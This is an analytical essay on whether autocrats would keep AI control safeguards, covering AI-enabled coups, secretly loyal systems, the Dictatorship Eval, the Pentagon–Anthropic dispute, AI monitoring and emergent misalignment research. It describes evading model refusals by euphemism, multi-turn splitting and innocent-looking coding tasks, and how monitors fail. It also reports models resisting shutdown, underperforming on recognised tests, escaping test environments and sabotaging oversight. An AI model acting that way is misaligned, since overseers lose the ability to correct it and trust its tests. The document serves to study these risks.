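A leader could make an AI workforce loyal to him personally, rather than to the law or the institution he heads. He would have to keep it from refusing unlawful orders, and leave out any rule against misuse that someone else could enforce. He would probably keep monitoring and the off switch, because he wants the workforce to obey him. This fits the weak version of the argument about incentives, in which an operator drops public safeguards and keeps control safeguards.

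An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve everyone but siding with one person when it mattered. Whoever planted the loyalty would have to prevent independent experts from auditing the system and its training. Filan suggested that a coup would be harder if AI systems were as diverse as people, but Davidson replied that 10% secretly loyal systems might be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The 10% could then present everyone else with a fait accompli, as a minority of soldiers can today.

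A sitting ruler, unlike a plotter, may be the victim of a hidden loyalty, since an engineer or a spy chief could plant one in the system that guards him. He would therefore want audits, but only by people he trusts who report only to him. He would keep audits as a control safeguard and remove only the independence that makes them useful to the public.

A few senior officials could also get exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their best systems with several parties, and that governments oversee those projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A ruler who wanted exclusive access would have to avoid these safeguards, but in a closed dictatorship he would hardly need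 to do anything, because the oversight and the independent suppliers would not exist.

Sharing access to an AI that can design weapons also adds risk, since each additional party might misuse it or let someone steal it. A ruler could sincerely give this as his reason for keeping the system to himself, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was his real reason.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. This would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. If this is right, a ruler who replaces his officials because they might disobey him also loses the people who could notice the AI disobeying him. Even if he kept all the safeguards meant to control the AI, he might have nobody left to operate them.

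This reasoning is about the future, since nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind. *AI-enabled coups* concentrates on systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. The historical evidence is also mixed, as Davidson acknowledges. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Elected leaders have more often become autocrats by gradually removing the checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. AI might help such a leader without replacing any soldiers, for example by giving him much better strategic advice than his opponents have.

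### Whether current models refuse

A ruler who buys or downloads an AI system gets whatever refusals its developer has trained into it. In March 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall tested the limits of these refusals in *The Dictatorship Eval*. He wrote 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarians, such as building a surveillance system, spreading disinformation, or hiding an AI model's safety problems from inspectors. Some involved companies rather than governments, such as a firm using customer data to find and target its critics.

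Hall put the scenarios to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level he asked directly for what he wanted. At harder levels he used euphemisms, spread the request over several turns, or put it in a document. At the hardest level he asked for a routine change to a program, and only the surrounding code showed what the program was for.

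Other language models scored each response from 1 to 5, in rotation so that no model judged its own answers. A score of 4 or 5 meant the model had refused or had meaningfully resisted the harmful part of the request.

Claude and GPT resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most of them. Grok complied with about half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. When Hall spread the request over several turns, Claude and GPT still resisted every time, Grok resisted much less, and DeepSeek always complied. GPT also resisted every request that came in a document, while Claude did somewhat worse on these.

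For example, GPT declined one direct request to build a system that would use facial recognition to identify protest organisers. In response to another, DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests.

The models barely differed at the hardest level, because all five did nearly everything Hall asked. GPT fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude added logging to a program that identified critics of a company and gave them worse answers. In a rare exception, Claude declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

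This is a serious weakness, because a real security service would seldom announce its purpose. It could divide a surveillance system into hundreds of small programming jobs, each innocent by itself. Bureaucracies have long divided work in a similar way, and a clerk who files one form may not know or ask where it goes. But a model that refused every job that might contribute to repression would be useless for a lot of ordinary work, since a police database and a library database need the same bug fixes.

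Hall had not yet compared the test's automated scores with human judgements, though he planned to. He ran the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions an organisation gives a model when deploying it, so the results do not show how they would respond if a ministry told them they were doing lawful police work. He tested models from early 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

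A more basic limit, Hall notes, is that he could test only the public versions. A head of government or a company executive with special access might change the model itself, and no test of the public version would detect this. His results are most relevant to a ruler who has to use a product without modifying it. Even that ruler needs only one capable model that complies, so refusals from Claude and GPT would not stop him if DeepSeek could do what he wanted.

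### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Elected governments can also object to limits on what they can do with AI. In 2026 the US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to lift two restrictions on the use of Claude.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

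In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave.

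The restriction on surveillance is a public safeguard. The restriction on autonomous weapons is partly a control safeguard, because an army also needs its weapons to pick the right targets. The department's incentives were therefore more complicated than those of a ruler who wants to persecute people. It had its own reasons to care whether Claude was reliable, but it wanted to judge that itself.

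Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever have a veto over it. If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

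Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's formal reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also objected that the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had become hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic gave the court linked this last complaint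 to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to how it had used Claude.

The department had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the District Court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract on 4 March, two days after the date of his memo, saying "we are very close here". But she accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

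On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk, and held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". As Bot Mutiny explains, the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not be expected to use old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

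Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deception and sabotage rather than a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind supported the opposite reading.

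On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, one designation had been set aside and the other was still in force.

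The department's chief technology officer said in September, while the case was still in court, that about 90% of its classified AI work had already moved off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A presidential memo in June had also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. This is a sensible control safeguard, because an army does not want its software to stop working in a battle, but it also prevents a supplier from adding a public safeguard later unless the government agrees.

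The dispute is good evidence that an elected government may see a public safeguard as an obstacle and go to some lengths to remove it, but not that the government wanted to do what the safeguard prohibited. Hegseth asked only for lawful uses, and an official with no plans to spy on Americans might still object to a company telling the military what it may do. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, so a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

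### Who should decide what an AI may refuse

Many people who dislike mass surveillance would still say that elected governments, not companies, should decide what an AI may refuse to do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this objection on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks the military cannot rely on an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

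Hall gives a more general version of this argument. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could come from an honest administrator or a dictator, and the model often can't tell which. Democracies already use elections and courts to govern how officials behave, and an unelected company could overrule those institutions by training its own political judgements into a model. Hall finds some truth in both this argument and the opposite view, that models without good values will become tools for whoever controls them. He wants models that can recognise what they are helping to build, but he wants democratic institutions, regulation and contracts to determine when they should act on it.

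Refusals can get in the way of legitimate work. A safeguard that stops a novice from making a biological weapon may also stop a public health agency from studying a disease. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to arrange suitable access.

Companies could also misuse their own power. Davidson and colleagues include the leaders of AI projects among the people who might stage a coup, and a company that decides alone what every government's AI will refuse already has a great deal of influence. It might abuse that influence by, for example, giving the AI hidden loyalties, so governments have good reason to want independent audits.

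But the objection is about who should write the rules, not whether an AI should ever refuse its operator. A legislature could require military AI to refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or to help cancel an election. The refusal would then have more democratic authority than the order. A president who wanted to remove that requirement could not appeal to democracy, because he would be overruling an elected body. An "all lawful uses" clause would not settle the matter either, because someone must still decide whether an order is lawful, and a ruler trying to seize power will say that it is.

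The objection is weakest in a dictatorship, where the public has not really chosen the government. But a company there is also least able to refuse. Anthropic could reject the Pentagon's terms and then sue because American courts can rule against the president. If a developer in a totalitarian state did the same, the ruler could seize the company, keep the model and order the engineers to remove its refusals.

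## Why a ruler would still want an AI that obeys

A ruler who has an AI system's refusals removed still needs the system to obey him. If it stops, he may lose the power he built it to protect. Even if he cares only about himself, he therefore has a reason to pay for control safeguards such as testing, monitoring and an off switch. This is the main objection to the strong conclusion that tyrants will neglect control safeguards as well as those that protect the public.

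### The ruler as the victim

Under the share-of-harm rule, a ruler does too little about safety when most of the damage would fall on other people. But if an AI took over the government and left the population alone, his share of the harm would be close to 1, so he would adopt almost any safeguard whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

If the AI killed everyone, the ruler would suffer only a small share of the total harm, but he would still lose everything he had. A safeguard would therefore be worth about as much to him as if he were the only person at risk.

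A dictator may also have more to lose than an elected leader, who usually keeps a pension and a house after losing office. Many deposed dictators have ended up in exile, in prison or dead. If so, a dictator should worry more than a democratic government about losing control of an AI.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Dictatorships Will Be Vulnerable to Algorithms* that autocrats have mostly lost power to their own subordinates, and that a dictator who gives an AI a lot of authority is creating a very capable new subordinate. The historical claim is well supported. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed only 32.

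An AI could take a ruler's power without deposing him. In his book *Nexus*, Harari gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who moved to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard from Rome. Sejanus acquired much of the emperor's power while Tiberius was still on the throne. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius learned of the danger from a letter that his sister-in-law sent by a trusted slave. If an AI had handled all his correspondence, he might never have seen the letter.

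Harari thinks this kind of capture would be much harder in a democracy. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says an AI that learned to manipulate the US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, it might have to manipulate only one person.

This doesn't show that an AI would want power, as ambitious ministers often do, because an AI's aims depend on how its developers trained it. But even an AI with no ambitions could be dangerous to a ruler, because his human subordinates could use it for their own purposes. During a banking scandal in Henan Province in 2022, local officials reportedly used pandemic health codes to protect themselves, turning depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*).

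Authoritarian governments require testing when they see a threat to themselves. Ball and Hackemann note that China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to check that their models give "safe" answers. These questions test what a chatbot says, not whether it would resist being switched off. But methods for aligning AI work for whoever uses them, so a dictator could save money by borrowing many of his control safeguards from researchers in freer countries.

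Most rulers would want an AI that obeys them, so they would not neglect control safeguards out of indifference. A self-interested ruler could still end up with too few safeguards if he misjudged the danger, was about to lose power anyway, had no effective safeguards available, or made the AI less obedient by removing its refusals.

### Misjudging the danger

A ruler will try to prevent a disaster only if he believes it could happen. He may think of AI as a machine like a tank, which has no plans of its own. Or he may accept that AI is dangerous but believe his engineers have dealt with the danger, because they are afraid to tell him otherwise, just as people in the Soviet Union were afraid to report bad news.

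Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how AI surveillance can mislead the leaders who rely on it. If leaders demand stability, local officials may suppress alerts and report fewer incidents. If leaders demand vigilance, they may exaggerate threats to look loyal. Companies that sell the systems may overstate how reliable they are. The software then turns this distorted information into figures that look objective, which a leader may trust more than an official's word.

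Control safeguards could fail in the same way. Suppose a ruler orders that every AI system must pass a shutdown test before it enters service. A laboratory director who will lose his job if the launch is late could choose an easy test, repeat a failed test until the system passes, or train the system on the test itself. The ruler would receive a certificate that the system had passed, but he would not have the safeguard he wanted and paid for.

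Dictators are often suspicious, and many have rival agencies check on one another. Such a ruler might distrust an AI sooner than an elected leader would, but he might also distrust the wrong people. Days before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Stalin received a warning from an agent inside the German air force headquarters and dismissed the agent as a "disinformer". A ruler could make the same kind of mistake by taking his safety engineers for saboteurs.

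This is probably the most common way for a self-interested ruler to lose control of an AI, because it requires only frightened subordinates, which most dictators have. However, it supports a weaker claim than the strong conclusion. The ruler would have control safeguards, but they would be worse than he thought. One obvious act of disobedience by an AI might also persuade him to spend a great deal on preventing the next. How much this helps depends on whether he can recover from the first serious failure.

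### Gambling when defeat is near

A ruler who expects to lose everything anyway has less to fear from an AI that escapes his control. Economists call taking big risks in such a position "gambling for resurrection". They used the term for nearly bankrupt banks that made very risky investments, since the owners would keep any winnings while depositors or the government bore most of the losses. In 1994, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to leaders at war.

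Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100 units and losing it at 0, whether he loses it to his generals or to an AI. He has an untested AI system with a 40% chance of keeping him in power. Otherwise it escapes his control and he falls. Six months of testing would raise the chance of success to 80%. A secure ruler is almost certain to last that long, but a ruler facing a revolt has only a 30% chance of doing so. The value of each choice is then:

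| Choice | Secure ruler | Ruler facing a revolt |
|---|---|---|
| Do without the AI | 95 | 10 |
| Use it now, untested | 40 | 40 |
| Test it for six months first | 79 | 24 |

The secure ruler does best without the AI, at least until it is much more reliable. The ruler facing a revolt does best by using it immediately, even though testing would double its chance of working. Using it untested raises his chance of survival from 10% to 40%, but it also creates a 60% chance that everyone else must live with an AI that nobody controls.

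Even this ruler would prefer an AI that obeyed him. He skips the tests because they take too long, but he would include an off switch if his engineers could install one in an hour. His decision also depends on his having no better alternative. If he could retire safely abroad, and valued that at 40 units, doing without the AI would be worth 46 units to him and he would no longer gamble. This assumes that he could not escape abroad after the AI had failed.

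Wars provide some evidence that leaders behave like this. In January 1917 Germany's leaders decided to let their submarines sink ships without warning, although they knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. In *War and Punishment*, the political scientist Hein Goemans argues that they expected severe punishment at home even after a modest defeat, so a larger defeat would be little worse for them. But he argues that highly repressive rulers have less reason to gamble, because they can suppress their opponents after a modest defeat and stay in power. A totalitarian ruler with firm control of the country is therefore less likely to gamble than a weaker autocrat.

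The ruler would also need to have a powerful AI system nearly ready when the crisis came, and to see the crisis coming, but coups often surprise their victims. Gambling is therefore a good explanation of why some rulers might omit control safeguards at certain moments, but not of how most would behave most of the time.

### When effective control is not for sale

A ruler may want control safeguards and be able to afford them, but find that they don't work well enough. One common safeguard is a monitor, often a second AI model, that reviews what an AI agent does, and sometimes its written reasoning, to block harmful actions. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence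 & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also acknowledges that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and gives an incident during the institute's own testing as an example. If this can happen at an institute that has specialist staff and publishes its bad results, a closed dictatorship would probably find control at least as difficult.

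These findings describe a trend in current models. They do not rule out control, since researchers may find better methods. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), an introduction to the subject, says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Monitoring is especially difficult when the target behaviour is rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider a surveillance system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Similarly, if an AI agent took a million actions and ten were sabotage, somebody would have to check about 10,000 false alarms. A ruler could give that job to another AI, but he would have to trust that one too. A more accurate monitor would produce fewer false alarms, and one that wrongly flagged one action in 100,000 would produce only about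 ten. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but that is true only if accuracy stays the same.

Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states are good at threatening people, but they cannot put an AI agent on trial or in prison, and it may be able to copy itself or move elsewhere. They also rely on loyalty to the nation or the party, which Veitch thinks an AI can only simulate.

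This argument underestimates the other ways to control a machine. A ruler needs only reliable obedience from an AI, not sincere loyalty. His engineers can retrain it, test thousands of copies of it or delete it, which no secret police force can do to a general. But Veitch is right that a dictator's experience of ruling by fear will not help him much here. He will depend on technical experts whose work he probably cannot judge.

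A ruler also has little reason to add a safeguard that barely works, even if he would bear all the harm himself. He could avoid the danger by not building the system, but may be unwilling to if he expects a rival to build one. If he builds it, he may lose control despite having done everything he could to keep it. An elected government could lose control in the same way, so this is a reason to fear powerful AI in general rather than evidence that tyrants would be careless with it.

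### Whether removing refusals weakens obedience

The objection assumes that a ruler can discard public safeguards while keeping control safeguards. An off switch is separate equipment, but a language model's refusals and obedience both come from training, and training that changes one kind of behaviour can change others. If teaching a model to persecute people also made it less obedient, a ruler who knew this would have a selfish reason to leave some public safeguards in place.

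Research on "emergent misalignment" provides evidence that this might happen. For a 2025 paper of that name, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each was a request for computer code, with an answer that contained security flaws and did not mention them. When they then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers at about 20%, compared with 0% before the training.

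Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither had the same broad effect, so the apparent purpose of the insecure code seemed to matter as well as the code itself.

Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then gave the models 44 test prompts and counted a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on incorrect answers in any one field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When a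 user wanted money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed them. Training on bad examples may therefore teach a model to act like a bad character in other situations too. A ruler might worry that an AI trained to be cruel to dissidents would eventually be cruel to him.

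One of their experiments used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, which is closer to what a ruler would do first. It scored 7% on the misalignment test because of problems in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly misaligned. Training it on incorrect advice then made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same training. This suggests that a model can lack refusals without being generally malicious, and that training it on harmful examples is riskier.

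Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards rather than from examples. The effect was stronger in models without safety training. A ruler who removed the system's refusals and then rewarded it for harmful work might therefore be taking a larger risk than one who only removed the refusals.

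The effect also varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of its training, scoring each from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. The scores did not clearly depend on model size.

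Newer models may be more resistant, but two models are too few to establish that. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, because its results on ordinary tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions fell by almost seven percentage points. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

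Other experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers had different lengths. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. That would help a ruler, but the results of *An Emergent Mirage* are a reason to be cautious about such quick fixes.

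A ruler might also be able to prevent the side effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a simple method in which developers tell the model during training that it is "a malicious, evil assistant", then leave this instruction out when they use the model. The model still learns the narrow harmful behaviour but is much less misaligned elsewhere, perhaps because the instruction already accounts for the bad examples.

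The separation may be incomplete, however. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-4.1 in this way and then tested it with other instructions. Substantial misalignment returned even when they told the model to be direct and honest. A regime that tested such a model only under ordinary conditions might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

No study shows that the training a regime would give its own AI must weaken the regime's control over it. Most of these experiments measured harmful answers to questions, and a model that recommends robbing a bank may still stop when its operator tells it to. Wang and colleagues found something closer to disobedience when they trained models to cheat on real coding tasks. The models were not broadly misaligned, but they were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A regime would also probably present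 persecution to its AI as lawful and patriotic work. That might prevent the side effect, as it did in the insecure code experiment when the code was requested for a computer security class.

Chinese chatbots, with their political censorship, are the closest thing to a real example, and they remain useful for other work. But political training may have made one of them, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant description of the customer. The model wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time without the description, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

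CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each description, so these percentages mean 68 flawed answers out of 250, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. It tried 121 descriptions, enough that a few would look bad by chance, but it also found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. Another AI model scored the code, and it was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

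CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code on purpose, and suggests emergent misalignment as one possible explanation. In that case, political training would have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, which led it to write worse code when those names appeared. The Chinese government administers Tibet, so a flawed control system there could harm the government too. But a model that writes bad code is still following instructions, and a government that noticed the problem could retrain it or use another one.

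## China's policy and practice on loss of control

If rulers want AI that obeys them, an authoritarian government with advanced AI should be trying to prevent a loss of control. China is the best test of this because it is the one-party state closest to the frontier. Its companies make the leading open-weight models. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the institute's July estimate that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at offensive cyber tasks.

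An argument about totalitarian rulers only partly applies to China. Most scholars call its government authoritarian, but they disagree about whether it has become totalitarian. Those who think it has point to the abolition of presidential term limits in 2018, the mass detention of Uyghurs and the Communist Party committees inside private companies. Others reply that the party tolerates a large private economy and interferes much less in people's private lives than it did under Mao.

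Most of the companies that build China's leading models are private, so the government is mainly a regulator, as it was with many of the coal mines it made safer. Outsiders can see much of what it asks of those companies, but almost nothing of how the army and the security services handle the AI they operate themselves, which would be more relevant to whether totalitarian rulers might build powerful AI without safeguards.

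China's example also can't show how dictatorships in general behave. China is fairly rich and trades with countries it may want to reassure, so a poorer or more isolated dictatorship might behave differently. There is little evidence from elsewhere. Russian companies such as Sber and Yandex build language models and have signed a voluntary code of ethics, but they have published little about whether they test for loss of control. North Korea has published almost nothing about the safety of its AI, and most of what outsiders know is about its hackers' use of foreign models.

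### Rules, frameworks and statements

The Chinese government has issued rules and guidance on AI almost every year since 2023. The main ones differ in whom they protect and whether anyone has to obey them:

| Date | Measure | Whom it protects | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | The state first, the public in part | Yes, companies that serve the public |
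| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Both | No |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Both | No |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Both | Only as regulators' guidance |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech on human control | Both | Not legally, but it guides officials |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Both | No |
| November 2026 | Essay in *Qiushi* | Both | No |
| November 2026 | Plan to speed up AI legislation | Unclear until there is a draft | Not yet |

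The interim measures have the most legal force. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They also prohibit discrimination and protect personal data. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. However, the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model that a company or ministry uses internally, although a loss of control could begin with such a model.

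Loss of control entered Chinese policy in September 2024, in a safety framework drawn up under the guidance of the internet regulator. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. In the 2025 version, this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in the AI's intelligence. That version also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

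The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that the second framework also covered open-source models and catastrophic risks more fully. It described China as trying to make frontier AI safer without heavy-handed regulation, which would make good evaluations critical. A company that ignored the loss-of-control scenario would not have broken any rule. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that the AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements. New guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

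The guidelines of May 2026 are more practical and cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than chatbots. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by an agent, and to recover from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These control safeguards protect bystanders as well as the operator. It is unclear what penalty a company would face for ignoring the guidelines, though Chinese companies seldom gain much by antagonising their regulator. More detailed standards may follow. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight, including one on testing agents and one on the security of agents that work together.

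In July 2026, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The speech was not law, but Chinese officials take their priorities from Xi. Within four months, almost the same words had appeared in a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, in the next safety framework, and in *Qiushi* itself.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, gives the most specific account of what could go wrong. It says AI is already showing a self-accelerating trend as systems learn to improve themselves, and it calls for vigilance about whether this will outrun human control. It describes models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, others that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and models that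 broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. These examples resemble incidents that American researchers and companies had already made public.

TC260 treats such behaviour as a challenge to people's ability to control and interrupt AI and to trust safety tests. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an authoritarian government will see control safeguards as unnecessary. But TC260 also calls innovation and development the "first priority", and its list of safety risks includes other countries' export controls, which is a complaint about trade policy.

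*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in *Qiushi* on 16 November under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slower development.

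In November, officials also announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*), which could turn parts of the frameworks into law. Courts already have some guidance on who should pay when AI causes harm. Under an opinion of the Supreme People's Court, the provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when a system is more autonomous. In terms of the share-of-harm rule, these standards raise a careless company's share if a victim can prove the carelessness, but they don't raise the government's share.

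### What Chinese developers do

Until recently, companies did much less on safety than the government's language might suggest. Thorbecke, writing about Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a published safety report. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that China's frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority.

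If so, what the rules require matters a great deal, because a lab that treats safety as compliance will work hard on the political tests it must pass before launch and less hard on loss of control, which it can ignore without penalty. Some of Asia Society's interviewees also said American restrictions on computing power undermine safety. They have an interest in saying so, but McLean and Whang's finding that accident damage rose under sanctions in non-democracies makes the claim more plausible.

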